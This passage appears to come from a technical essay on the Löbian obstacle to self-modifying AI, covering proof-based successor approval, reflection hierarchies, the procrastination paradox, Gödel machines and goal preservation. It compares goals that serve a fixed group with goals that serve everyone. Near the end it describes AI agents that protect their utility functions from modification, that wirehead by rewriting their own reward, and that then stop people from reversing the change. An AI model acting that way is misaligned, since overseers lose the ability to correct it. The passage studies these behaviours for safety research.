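A theory cannot certify itself, but a stronger theory can certify it. Let T₀ be the original theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus, for each sentence S, the axiom that if T₀ proves S, then S. An agent that reasons in T₁ can complete the approval argument for a successor that reasons in T₀, because the added axioms supply the missing step. In the same way, T₂ can certify T₁, and T₃ can certify T₂.

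An agent that starts with T₃ can therefore hand over to T₂, then to T₁ and then to T₀. The process stops there because the last version has no general argument for another successor that reasons in T₀. Starting with a higher theory postpones the problem. This is true even if the agent starts with a theory that contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on without end. The agent could use that theory to certify any one of them, but it has to choose a particular one for its successor, say the billionth, and from then on the number of further handovers is finite.

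Using a stronger theory for the successor doesn't help either. A stronger theory proves everything that T proves, so an agent that could prove the stronger theory sound could also prove T sound, which Löb's theorem rules out.

The AI also loses the ability to prove some theorems at each handover. Logicians illustrate this with a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, a branching tree that grows new branches after each cut according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but it cannot prove the single statement that covers all heights. If we add the principle that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, the single statement follows, because Peano arithmetic can prove that it has a proof for each height. So an agent with the added principle can prove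 that the player always wins, but a successor that reasons in plain Peano arithmetic cannot.

An AI that looks after people may never need theorems about hydras. A builder who wants only 1,000 rewrites could start with T₁₀₀₀ and might not need the theorems that the AI loses along the way. But the loss is awkward for an AI that is meant to become more capable with every rewrite, because each successor has to reason in a weaker mathematical theory than its predecessor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to continue a sequence of agents forever without falling below a fixed level of mathematical strength, though with odd side effects.

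The new axioms in T₁, T₂ and the later theories concern only what earlier theories prove, so an AI that serves 100 people and one that serves everyone would lose the same theorems at the same handovers.

### Trusting an assistant

An agent can run into trouble even before it lets a successor act. Later in 2013, Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St Louis, described several such cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*.

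In one case, a machine may perform an action only after it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory to look for a proof of A, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine can then establish that A is provable, but it cannot conclude that A is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed. In a related case, the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out, so the machine cannot perform the action.

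Weaver pointed out that changing the rule so that "A is provable" permits any action that A permits would deal with both cases. However, this change is not enough if the machine proves "either A is true or A is provable". Either half would permit the action, but the machine has not proved which half is true, and the combined sentence is not on its list of sentences that permit the action.

The change fails again if the machine has to prove a statement about every number n. It may be able to prove that each instance is provable without being able to prove the general statement. Weaver showed that every consistent theory of the relevant kind has this gap. Take the claim "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". If the claim is true for a given n, a finite check proves it. If it is false, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim. The theory can therefore prove that every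 instance is provable. If it could then prove "no n encodes a proof of 0 = 1", it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Both running goals are general statements, since each begins "for every x". If the machine can prove for each of the 100 people on the list that an action keeps that person alive, it can combine the proofs into one that covers the whole list, provided that T also proves that the list has no other names. The same is possible for eight billion people, although the proof would be enormous and T would need a complete register of the living. Weaver's gap arises only when the number of cases has no limit, as with a goal that covers all future generations, whether of humanity or of one family.

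A more drastic change would have the machine ignore the difference between truth and provability when deciding what to permit, deleting every "it is provable that" from a sentence before acting on it. Weaver showed that this can turn truths into falsehoods. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent". Deleting the references to provability turns this into "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

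Another rule allows an action if it is safe or if T proves that this same rule allows it. This rule allows every action, because T can prove that the rule allows an action without proving that the action is safe. Let A be "the rule allows b", where b is any action. By the definition of the rule, T proves "if □A, then A", so by Löb's theorem T proves A, and the rule therefore allows b.

Weaver considered delegation to a second agent harder than any of his other cases. The machine that consults an assistant has to accept a judgement about only one sentence, but an agent that hands over control must endorse every judgement its successor might ever make, which brings back the principle T cannot prove. He proposed a repair based on rational justification instead of truth, but conceded that the version for delegation was nonstandard.

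### Why Rice's theorem is a different limit

People sometimes confuse the Löbian obstacle with Rice's theorem, a better-known result about programs. A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no program can always tell correctly whether an arbitrary program has it.

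The trick Moser and colleagues used against their gate also works here. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that can tell whether any given program will ever order poison for a person on the list. We can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

The result is the same if we replace "a person on the list" with "any living person". In both cases, a program that does nothing never orders poison and a program that orders it for everybody does, so both properties are non-trivial. Rice's theorem therefore passes the replacement test, as Löb's theorem does.

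Some programs can still be proved safe. The theorem concerns a checker that must handle every program, including those written to defeat it, but an engineer can design a program so that it has a proof. For example, suppose a program goes through the 100 names, sends each person a vaccination reminder and then stops. We can prove that it will finish because it keeps a count of the remaining names, the count falls by one each time, and the program stops when the count reaches zero.

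Engineers use the same idea on a larger scale. They write in programming languages that only permit programs that finish, or they divide a system's possible states into a finite number of groups and record every move between groups that might be possible. A computer can then search this map for a path that leads to disaster. If it finds none, the system is safe. A system may still be safe when the search does find a path, because the map can include moves that never happen, but the engineers can reject that design and try another. A self-improving AI can likewise discard successors it does not understand, since it chooses which ones to build.

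This freedom doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent wants to replace a slow method of sorting lists with a fast one. It can prove that the two methods always give the same output, so the successor would do exactly what the agent would have done, only sooner. But its rule requires a proof that the replacement will lead to G, and the agent has no general proof that its own future actions will lead to G, so it can't approve the change. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, described a dilemma in a model based on formal logic, where naive approaches either fail to justify even obviously safe rewrites or allow an agent to put off an important task forever. They argued that these problems matter beyond their model.

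### Whether working AIs need such proofs

People plan their own future conduct without proving anything about it, and this seems to work. If an AI can do the same, the Löbian obstacle may never arise in a working system. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that the problem has little bearing on people, who do not rewrite themselves much.

Another reader thought the paper's model was unlikely to resemble any AI that people would build. This reader thought one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it assesses positions according to which assessments win more games. If there are, say, ten billion comparably plausible models, the reader argued, research on any one of them will probably be irrelevant, and it would be better to wait until the design of advanced AI is clearer.

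Yudkowsky had conceded in the post that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He defended it with an analogy to chess. A method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from a computer that can beat a grandmaster. But people who cannot describe even that method, he argued, are confused about chess and have no hope of building such a computer. He admitted he could not be certain that the analogy held for self-modifying AI.

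The analogy is a fair reply to the complaint that the model is too simple, but it doesn't really answer the complaint that it may model the wrong thing. The paper's agents use ordinary logic, in which a theorem stays proved however many new facts the agent learns. An agent that reasons with probabilities may have to withdraw a conclusion when new evidence arrives, and the paper left open how such agents should approve their successors. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, but as Demski and colleagues note, he did not show that such reasoners would keep their properties.

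A third reader proposed avoiding the problem with an AI that cannot rewrite the part of its program that contains its goal. It could change its beliefs freely, but its goal and methods of thinking would stay fixed. The same reader recognised that this has a weakness, because a goal has meaning only in the context of certain beliefs. If the AI changes its mind about what counts as a living person, it has in effect changed both the list goal and the everyone goal, even if the protected code is unchanged.

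Yudkowsky's best argument for something like proof concerns repetition. He denied that he was looking for absolute safety. His worry was that each rewrite might carry a small risk of catastrophe, independent of the others, and that a self-improving AI would rewrite itself many times. If the risk at each rewrite is p, the chance that the goal survives n rewrites is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 0.1 per cent and 1,000 rewrites:

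(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Suppose each rewrite carries an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of changing the AI's goal. An engineer might reasonably call each rewrite safe, but the goal has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 of them and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving the first 1,000, the AI would need to keep the risk per rewrite to about 1 in 100,000.

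Yudkowsky thought statistical testing was unsuitable for changes that could damage the goal. A proof is as reliable as its axioms. If the axioms are true, the thousandth proof adds no more risk than the first, provided the hardware works correctly, and a computer chip is a very predictable environment. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the axioms are false in a way that matters, the total risk from this source stays at 5 per cent however many rewrites follow. A series of unproved rewrites with a risk of 0.1 per cent each starts out much safer, but its total risk passes 5 per cent at the 52nd rewrite.

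The same reasoning partly answers the point about human beings. A copy of a careful person's mind, running on a computer, might try to improve itself through a billion small changes without losing its values. Ordinary good judgement is wrong far more often than once in a billion decisions, so the copy would either lose its values or stop after a small number of changes.

But the calculation depends on the risk staying the same, which is doubtful. Each successor is supposed to be more capable than the last, and it may also be more careful. If the risk began at 0.1 per cent and halved with every rewrite, the total risk would stay below 0.2 per cent, however many rewrites there were. The calculation also depends on nobody repairing the damage. If the AI's overseers noticed and reversed nine errors out of ten, the chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites would rise from 37 per cent to about 90 per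 cent. So the case for proof is strongest in a hard takeoff by an AI that does not become much better at avoiding mistakes.

The formula contains only the size of the risk at each rewrite and the number of rewrites, so it applies equally to an AI that serves everyone and one that serves a favoured group. The risk could still differ between the two goals, and the narrower goal is not necessarily safer. The list goal depends on a stored list of 100 names, any of which a faulty rewrite might corrupt, while the everyone goal needs no list. But an error in one name would endanger one person, whereas an error in the meaning of "LivingNow" might endanger billions.

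## Ways round the obstacle and the goals they allow

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving that everything its own theory proves is true. To approve a successor, though, the agent only has to know that whatever the successor's theory proves about the goal is true. How strong this requirement is depends on the logical form of the goal. Most of the known ways round the obstacle rely on this dependence, and they suit some goals better than others. One of them might therefore suit a favoured group's goals better than everyone's.

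Here, an agent "trusts" a theory about statements of a certain form if the agent's own theory proves that all statements of that form provable in the other theory are true.

### Why "always" takes less trust than "eventually"

Some goals depend on a condition that a computer can check for any given day, such as "everyone on the list has food today". An "always" goal requires the condition to hold every day, forever, while an "eventually" goal requires it to hold on at least one day, with no deadline.

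An agent with an "always" goal can trust any theory that it knows to be consistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held in December 2013, gives the argument. Applied to food, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the successor's theory proves that everyone on the list has food every day.
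2. Suppose that somebody on the list nevertheless has none on day 5,000.
3. A finite calculation confirms this, and the successor's theory can reproduce the calculation as a proof.
4. The theory then proves both that everyone has food on day 5,000 and that somebody doesn't, so it is inconsistent.

So if the theory is consistent, there is no such day. Line 3 assumes that the world behaves like a computation, with only a limited amount happening before any given day. On that assumption, Fallenstein counts "do not destroy the world" as a qualifying goal.

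The argument fails for "eventually" goals. Suppose the successor's theory proves that the machine will vaccinate Ann on some day, but the machine never does. Each day's check shows that she has not been vaccinated yet, but no number of these checks contradicts "on some day", so the theory can prove the result of every check and remain consistent.

One such theory is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic". The axiom is false, but the theory is consistent because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that there is no such number. An existence statement asserts that a checkable condition holds for at least one number or day. An agent with an "eventually" goal must therefore know that its successor's theory is right about existence statements, or at least about those that concern the agent's own goal.

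### An endless sequence of theories

An agent that hands over to weaker and weaker theories in the ordinary way runs out of them after a finite number of steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this with a "waterfall", an endless sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … in which each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence fits a definition of this kind, although the definition looks circular because each theory refers to the next and there is no last one to start from.

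The waterfall has a worse defect. Fallenstein points out that its theories are consistent but unsound, so an agent that relies on them can prove false things. At the 2013 workshop Fallenstein and Paul Christiano constructed a sound sequence by demanding less trust. In their version Uₙ is Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

- If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

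ZFC is the standard list of axioms for set theory, and it suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics. If ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic can prove that the number 7, for example, does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and so U₇ proves that U₈ is consistent. The same argument works for any other number.

If Peano arithmetic could show in a single proof that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, a version of Löb's argument would make U₀ inconsistent. The condition about ZFC prevents this. Peano arithmetic can check the condition for each number separately, but it cannot prove that the condition holds for all numbers, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

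The argument that U₀ is in fact consistent begins with the case where ZFC contains a contradiction. Suppose 1,000 is the smallest number encoding a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axiom of U₁₀₀₀ then has a false condition and adds nothing, so U₁₀₀₀ is just Peano arithmetic. U₉₉₉ is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and each earlier theory, back to U₀, likewise adds the consistency of the next one. ZFC can prove that all of these theories are consistent. It can therefore prove "if ZFC is inconsistent, U₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if U₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".

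Suppose that U₀ is inconsistent. Then ZFC could prove this, and from it prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, so ZFC would be inconsistent. Hence if ZFC is consistent, so is U₀. The later theories are then consistent too, each because the one before it is. If U₁ were inconsistent, for example, U₀ could prove both that U₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. Since every theory in the sequence is consistent, every added axiom is true, so the theories are sound.

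An agent that reasons in U₀ and has an "always" goal can thus approve a successor that reasons in U₁, which can approve one that reasons in U₂, and so on without end. Each handover still loses some proving power, since Uₙ can prove that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent and Uₙ₊₁ cannot. But logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, a kind of infinite number, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. The measured strength therefore stays the same after some finite number of handovers.

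### The procrastination paradox

Giving agents more trust than this can lead to the endless delay that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox.

Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button at least once. Each day's agent can press it or leave it to the next day's agent, and may do either only if its theory proves that somebody will then press the button. Suppose also that, as in the original waterfall, each agent can assume that whatever the next agent's theory proves is true. The first agent can reason that its successor will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button, and that this proof will be correct. This proves that somebody will press the button even if the first agent doesn't, so the first agent may leave it alone. Every later agent can reason in the same way, and if they all leave the button alone, nobody ever presses it.

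Every theory in the sequence has then proved a false existence statement, so the waterfall is unsound. The theories are still consistent, because each day that passes shows only that nobody has pressed the button yet. Fallenstein's sequence avoids this problem because knowing that the next theory is consistent gives an agent no reason to believe its existence statements.

In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, one reader doubted that real agents could forever leave a button for their successors to press, because in a finite universe the chain of successors ends and the last agent must press it. Another reader gave the best defence they could find for taking the problem seriously. They argued that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal system that misses this does not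 capture how people reason about infinite situations and gives us less reason to be confident in an AI that uses it. This defence seems right, but the practical danger is small for any goal with a deadline.

The paradox can also do constructive work. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from a theorem that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, each of which proves the next one 2-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if all its theorems of the form "for some x, for every y, a checkable condition holds" are true. The button gives a short proof of the theorem:

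1. Let agent n press the button exactly when its theory, Uₙ, has no proof that somebody presses it.
2. "Somebody presses it" then means that for some agent, every possible proof in its theory fails to prove this very statement. This has the form that 2-consistency covers.
3. Uₙ can reason that either Uₙ₊₁ has no such proof, in which case agent n + 1 presses the button, or Uₙ₊₁ has one, in which case its 2-consistency makes the statement true.
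4. So every Uₙ proves that somebody presses the button.
5. So nobody presses it, and every theory has proved a false statement of the form in question.

Łełyk and Walsh ask how far the theorem extends to sequences too complicated for any program to list, and find that the answer depends partly on how one presents the sequence.

The theorem covers goals of the form "for some day, for every later day", such as "from some day on, nobody on the list ever goes hungry again". A programmable sequence of theories therefore cannot pass on trust about all such goals for ever. The obstacle is the same if we replace "on the list" with "in the world", because the goal still has that form.

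Simple "eventually" goals require less trust than that, and an endless sequence of theories is possible for them. We can adapt Fallenstein's axiom to read "if n does not encode a ZFC proof of a false existence statement, then every existence statement that Uₙ₊₁ proves is true". If ZFC proves no false existence statements, we can confirm the condition for each n in Peano arithmetic by finding an example that makes any existence statement proved by n true, although the search may be extremely long. Fallenstein's argument then carries over with small changes, and the theories are sound. An agent that reasons in one of them can therefore prove that it is all right to leave the button alone only if somebody will in fact press it.

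### Four goals compared

None of these results refers to who benefits from the goal, but we can apply them to a fixed list of 100 people and to an open-ended class, such as every human who will ever live. We can check the conditions "has food on day t" and "has had the vaccine by day t" for a given person and day.

| Goal | Logical form | What the agent must know about the successor's theory |
|---|---|---|
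| Always, fixed list: everyone on the list has food every day | For every day, a checkable condition holds | It is consistent |
| Always, open class: every human being has food on every day of their life | For every person and every day, a checkable condition holds | It is consistent |
| Eventually, fixed list: everyone on the list gets the vaccine on some day | For some day, a checkable condition holds | Its existence statements are true |
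| Eventually, open class: every human being who will ever live gets the vaccine on some day | For every person, for some day, a checkable condition holds | Its existence statements are true |

The two "always" goals have the same logical form. A single number can encode both a person and a day, so "for every person and every day" is no more complicated than "for every day". If the successor's theory wrongly proved the goal, a finite calculation for some person and some day would expose the error, as with the list.

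The two "eventually" goals differ in logical form. With a fixed list, we can replace 100 claims about 100 days with the single claim that there is a day by which everyone on the list has had the vaccine. If new people keep arriving forever, there may never be such a day, even if each of them eventually gets the vaccine. The goal then has to take the form "for every person, there is a day", which logicians rank as more complex than a claim that something exists.

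Even so, it takes no more trust:

1. Suppose the successor's theory proves "for every person, there is a day on which that person gets the vaccine".
2. For each particular person, the theory then also proves "there is a day on which this person gets the vaccine", and the agent's theory can prove that it does.
3. This is an existence statement, so by the agent's trust it is true.
4. Since this holds whichever person we take, everyone gets the vaccine on some day.

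The trust in line 3 has to be a single principle that covers all persons at once, which proof theorists call uniform reflection. A separate principle for each person would not be enough because, as Weaver found, a theory can prove every case without proving the general statement. Conversely, an existence statement is a special case of the longer form, so trusting a theory about one form is equivalent to trusting it about the other.

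The agent therefore needs more trust when "always" is changed to "eventually", but not when the list is changed to the open class. A family's goal that each of its members be cured some day requires more trust between successive AIs than a charity's goal that no human being ever be tortured. Goals that serve only a favoured group can also cover an open class.

The list goal and the everyone goal from the opening section are easier than any of the four. Both concern a fixed population and the year 2100, so a finite check settles each. An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can therefore trust that theory about both goals.

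### Trusting an exact copy

Agents that use Fallenstein's sequence must change their theory at every handover. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a later MIRI workshop, treats this as a serious flaw. An agent with a strict safety rule may be unable to prove that it will itself be safe tomorrow. It would then prefer to destroy itself, or at least to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

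Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other solution, parametric polymorphism, lets an agent keep the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ, for a whole number whose value it leaves open, along with a rule:

- If κ is greater than 0, then whatever this theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the agent may take an action only if it proves that everyone on the list will have food for the next κ days, counting today. Tomorrow's agent will apply the same test. Today's agent cannot conclude that tomorrow's proof is right about all κ days, but by the rule it can conclude that the proof is right about the first κ − 1. If today's agent also proves that its own action secures food for today, it has proved that there will be food for κ days. If κ is 0, the test covers no days, so the agent has nothing to prove.

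We can show that the theory is sound by taking the values of κ in order. When κ is 0, the rule does not apply, so everything the theory proves is true for that value. This makes the rule correct when κ is 1, which makes it correct when κ is 2, and so on. The agent's proof therefore covers any finite number of days. Löb's theorem is not a problem here, because the theory never proves that κ is greater than 0 and so never proves unconditionally that whatever it proves is true.

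For the same reason, the agent will not procrastinate. Since κ might be 0, it cannot rely on a successor's promise to press the button some day, so it has to press the button itself or find a direct proof that its successor will. The method therefore suits "always" goals, but it gives the agent no general argument for handing an "eventually" goal to a successor. The countdown works the same way whether the agent counts days of food for 100 people or for everyone alive.

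*Vingean Reflection* also describes problems that polymorphism fails to solve. In one, an agent facing a difficult calculation sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, work out the problem and settle on an action. Copying that action would save time, but the agent trusts its copies only about future decisions, not the present one, so it has to do the calculation itself. One reader thought this was the right result, because if an agent took whatever action it learned it was about to take, an outsider could make it do anything by telling it that it would. The author replied by adding the condition that the copy must have decided without imitating anybody.

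An agent has a related problem when it relies on its own past proofs. If it is short of memory and looks up a theorem in its notebook, it can conclude only that the theorem is provable, like the machine whose assistant reports a proof.

### Acting on something weaker than truth

Weaver's solution lets the agent act on such a theorem anyway. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, he extends Peano arithmetic with assertibility, where a sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. One axiom allows a step from "A" to "A is assertible". He leaves out the step from "A is assertible" to "A", because accepting it would mean trusting every justification, including those that rely on that same step.

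The extended theory can prove that every one of its own theorems is assertible, which is a mild form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out. Weaver also shows that if the original arithmetic is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. In that case, builders who let a machine act on assertible sentences will not be misled about any goal they can write in arithmetic, whether the goal is for something to hold always or to happen eventually.

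Weaver's axioms also remove a difficulty with open classes. If each case of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. So if a machine can show, for each future person, that "this person will have food" is assertible, it may act as if it had proved that all future people will have food. But the assurance that this is safe comes from Weaver's argument about the theory, and the machine itself still cannot infer that a statement is true from its being assertible.

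Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for the source of the obstacle in the logic of knowledge and belief. In S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. It follows that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Suppose the agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge, such as "if I know this sentence, then 0 = 1". Löb's proof then works with "knows" in place of "proves", and it follows that the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has a similar problem. It assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent, and from this one can derive that the agent believes a contradiction.

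Ahrenbach removes one of the troublesome axioms and presents two logics that avoid the collapse. He is unwilling to give up the principle that knowledge is true, because that would need a philosophical defence he doesn't offer. The obvious alternative is to let an agent know something without knowing that it knows it. An agent that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory can't do this. Any theory with ordinary arithmetic can verify its own proofs, so whenever such an agent knows something, it also knows that it knows it, whether the designer wants this or not. The axioms apply to every sentence alike, whatever the agent's goals, so removing one doesn't help an AI that serves one group more than an AI that serves another.

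### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result*, a recent online post, describes a very simple way for a proof-based agent to accept itself. In its example, someone asks a program whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. The designer wants it to take the chocolate and to accept a wide range of successors, as long as every later program in the chain also takes the chocolate.

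In the natural design, a program is good if every chain of successors that starts with it keeps taking chocolate, and a program must prove that a successor is good before accepting it. Such a program cannot accept a copy of itself, because its theory would have to prove that any program it can prove good really is good, and Löb's theorem rules this out.

The post redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that can be proved good in this same sense. A program that accepts successors only on the basis of such proofs trivially meets the second condition, so it can prove itself good and accept a copy of itself. The designer must still believe that the theory is sound to conclude that the whole chain will take chocolate. The program also remains rather rigid, since it rejects a successor that would act on a proof that a proof exists.

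"Every program in the chain takes the chocolate" is an "always" goal. The argument is unchanged if we replace taking the chocolate with giving food to everyone on a list, or to everyone alive. But it fails for an "eventually" goal. Suppose we call a program good if it presses a button or hands over to a successor for which there is a proof that it is good. Now consider a program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself. By the definition, this program is good if there is a proof that it is good, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. So even if the theory is sound, a program that never presses the button counts as good.

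### Trust in probabilities

An agent that assigns probabilities can trust itself approximately. In 2013 Christiano and several colleagues described a logic that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. It can state these probabilities to any desired accuracy but never exactly, and this slight imprecision prevents paradox. An example is the sentence "this sentence has a probability of less than one half". If its probability were 0.4, the logic would have to treat the sentence as true and give it a probability of 1. If it were 0.6, the logic would have to treat the sentence as false and give it a probability of 0. At exactly one half, the logic can leave open whether the probability is below one half, so no contradiction arises.

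The vagueness does not prevent procrastination. The post on reflective oracles shows why using a simpler device, an oracle that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even if those programs consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the chance that a later agent presses it is less than 1, and otherwise may choose whether to press it. Suppose the chance that agent 10 or any later agent presses the button were less than 1. The chance for agent 11 onwards would also be less than 1, so agent 10 would have to press it, making the chance 1, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so the oracle must always give a probability of 1 that the agent or a later one presses the button. But this does not require any particular agent to press it, and it is consistent for none of them ever to do so.

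Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals in which sufficiently late actions make little difference. If a vaccine loses 1 per cent of its value for each day of delay, it is worth about 37 per cent as much after 100 days and almost nothing after 1,000. An agent that maximises expected value then has a reason to act now. This restriction fits many "eventually" goals but not some "always" goals. One participant asked whether there is any length of time for which a wonderful civilisation could survive and then die, and be almost as good as one that survived indefinitely, and a family might ask the same about its own line.

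Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them as they compute, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. A comment under *Working through a small tiling result* explains that an inductor comes to trust its future self. If it learns that it will later give a sentence a probability of 80 per cent, it tends towards giving it that probability now.

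This self-trust holds whether the sentence contains "always" or "eventually", but only in the limit. According to the comment, an inductor can still make any finite number of badly grounded judgements, and the first handover to a successor might rest on one of them. The theorem doesn't establish how soon an inductor becomes reliable about a given subject. The builders might therefore have to wait different lengths of time for reliable judgements about a small group's goals and about everyone's, even though the same theorem covers both.

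Some researchers now prefer probabilities to proofs. One participant in the discussion of Abram Demski's November 2024 post *seeking collaborators* had lost interest in approaches built around Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and relied on less suspicious-looking solutions. The theorem of Demski and colleagues on agents that choose a whole policy at once belongs to this newer work. It assumes that the agent correctly predicts which choices its future self will consider best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption and finds that if a mistake in the prediction lowers expected utility by at most a small amount, a self-modification can look better than leaving the program alone by at most that same amount. This apparent advantage vanishes only if the mistake shrinks to zero as the agent learns, across all the observations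 it might make.

Demski has since turned to trust between different reasoners. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile on the research training programme's site, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI.

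## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

An agent that acts only on proof must be certain before it acts. Most models of AI use a utility function instead, so the agent can act when the outcome is uncertain. If the agent can edit its own program, it can also edit the utility function. An AI built to protect 100 people might then give itself an easier task and stop protecting them.

### The Gödel machine

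*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) combines a utility function with a requirement for proof. The machine it describes starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs rest on axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each computation uses, whatever the builders know about the environment, and the machine's initial code and utility function. The second program looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now would yield higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

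A machine that leaves its code as it is continues to search for rewrites. Suppose its present program is worth 50 units if it never changes, and the machine finds a rewrite worth 60. If it would find one worth 100 tomorrow by continuing to search, leaving the code alone is worth almost 100, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove that the rewrite worth 60 is an improvement. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, meaning the best one available given the machine's resources and its initial method of search.

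The machine's usual utility is the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of the input are both 1. The builders can choose a different utility, and a later overview of AI, *2006* (2007), calls the goal an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". They would connect the reward to different facts about the world depending on whether the machine was meant to serve 100 people or everyone, but the argument for global optimality would stay the same. Both machines would also share a weakness, since either might find a way to set the input bits that trigger its reward.

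The choice of utility function can still affect what the machine is able to prove. Schmidhuber notes that for some pathological combinations of environment and utility function, the machine can never prove that any rewrite is useful. For example, a rewrite may help only if a certain computation runs forever. If it does, but the axioms are too weak to prove it, the machine must pass up the improvement. This could happen whether the rewrite would feed one family or the whole world. A proof that a rewrite is useful may also have to rely on what the rewritten machine will later prove, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

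Another overview, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, claims that if there is no provably useful way to rewrite the machine's initial software, humans will not find one either. This is too strong. Engineers often adopt improvements because they work in tests, and the later Darwin Gödel Machine accepts rewrites on that basis.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

The Gödel machine evaluates each rewrite using its current utility function. Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to do something similar in *The Basic AI Drives*. He called such tendencies drives because they will be present unless the designers counteract them. He expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification.

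Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. In their model, time passes in steps. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the policy, or the utility function, that it will have at the next step. The environment then sends back an observation. A utility function u gives each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores over time:

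u(step 1) + γu(step 2) + γ²u(step 3) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.99, a perfect score at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

The agent in the model is more powerful than a real agent would be, because it can make any rewrite at any step and knows what the rewrite will do. The model also assumes that the agent's observations and utility depend only on what it does in the world, not on how it has edited itself.

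Everitt and colleagues distinguish three agents, which differ in how they evaluate an action that installs a new policy or utility function:

| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects its future actions to follow | Effect on rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have at the time | Its present policy | It has a reason to give itself an easier goal |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | It is indifferent between good and bad rewrites |
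| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have at the time | It makes only harmless rewrites |

It is optimal for the hedonistic agent to install a utility function that always gives a score of 1, because it then expects the maximum total whatever happens in the world. Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the AI change its own utility function by typing a command. Once it does, the AI has a perfect score without winning a game, and only needs to stop anyone from reversing the change.

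The ignorant agent can damage its own program by accident, because it assumes that it will continue to follow its present policy even after replacing that policy. Two actions with the same direct effect on the world therefore look equally good to it, even if one also wrecks its program. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and damage its computer, because its predictions leave out how the damage would affect its later decisions.

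The realistic agent keeps its goal, provided that its initial policy is the best possible one according to its initial utility function. The proof goes step by step:

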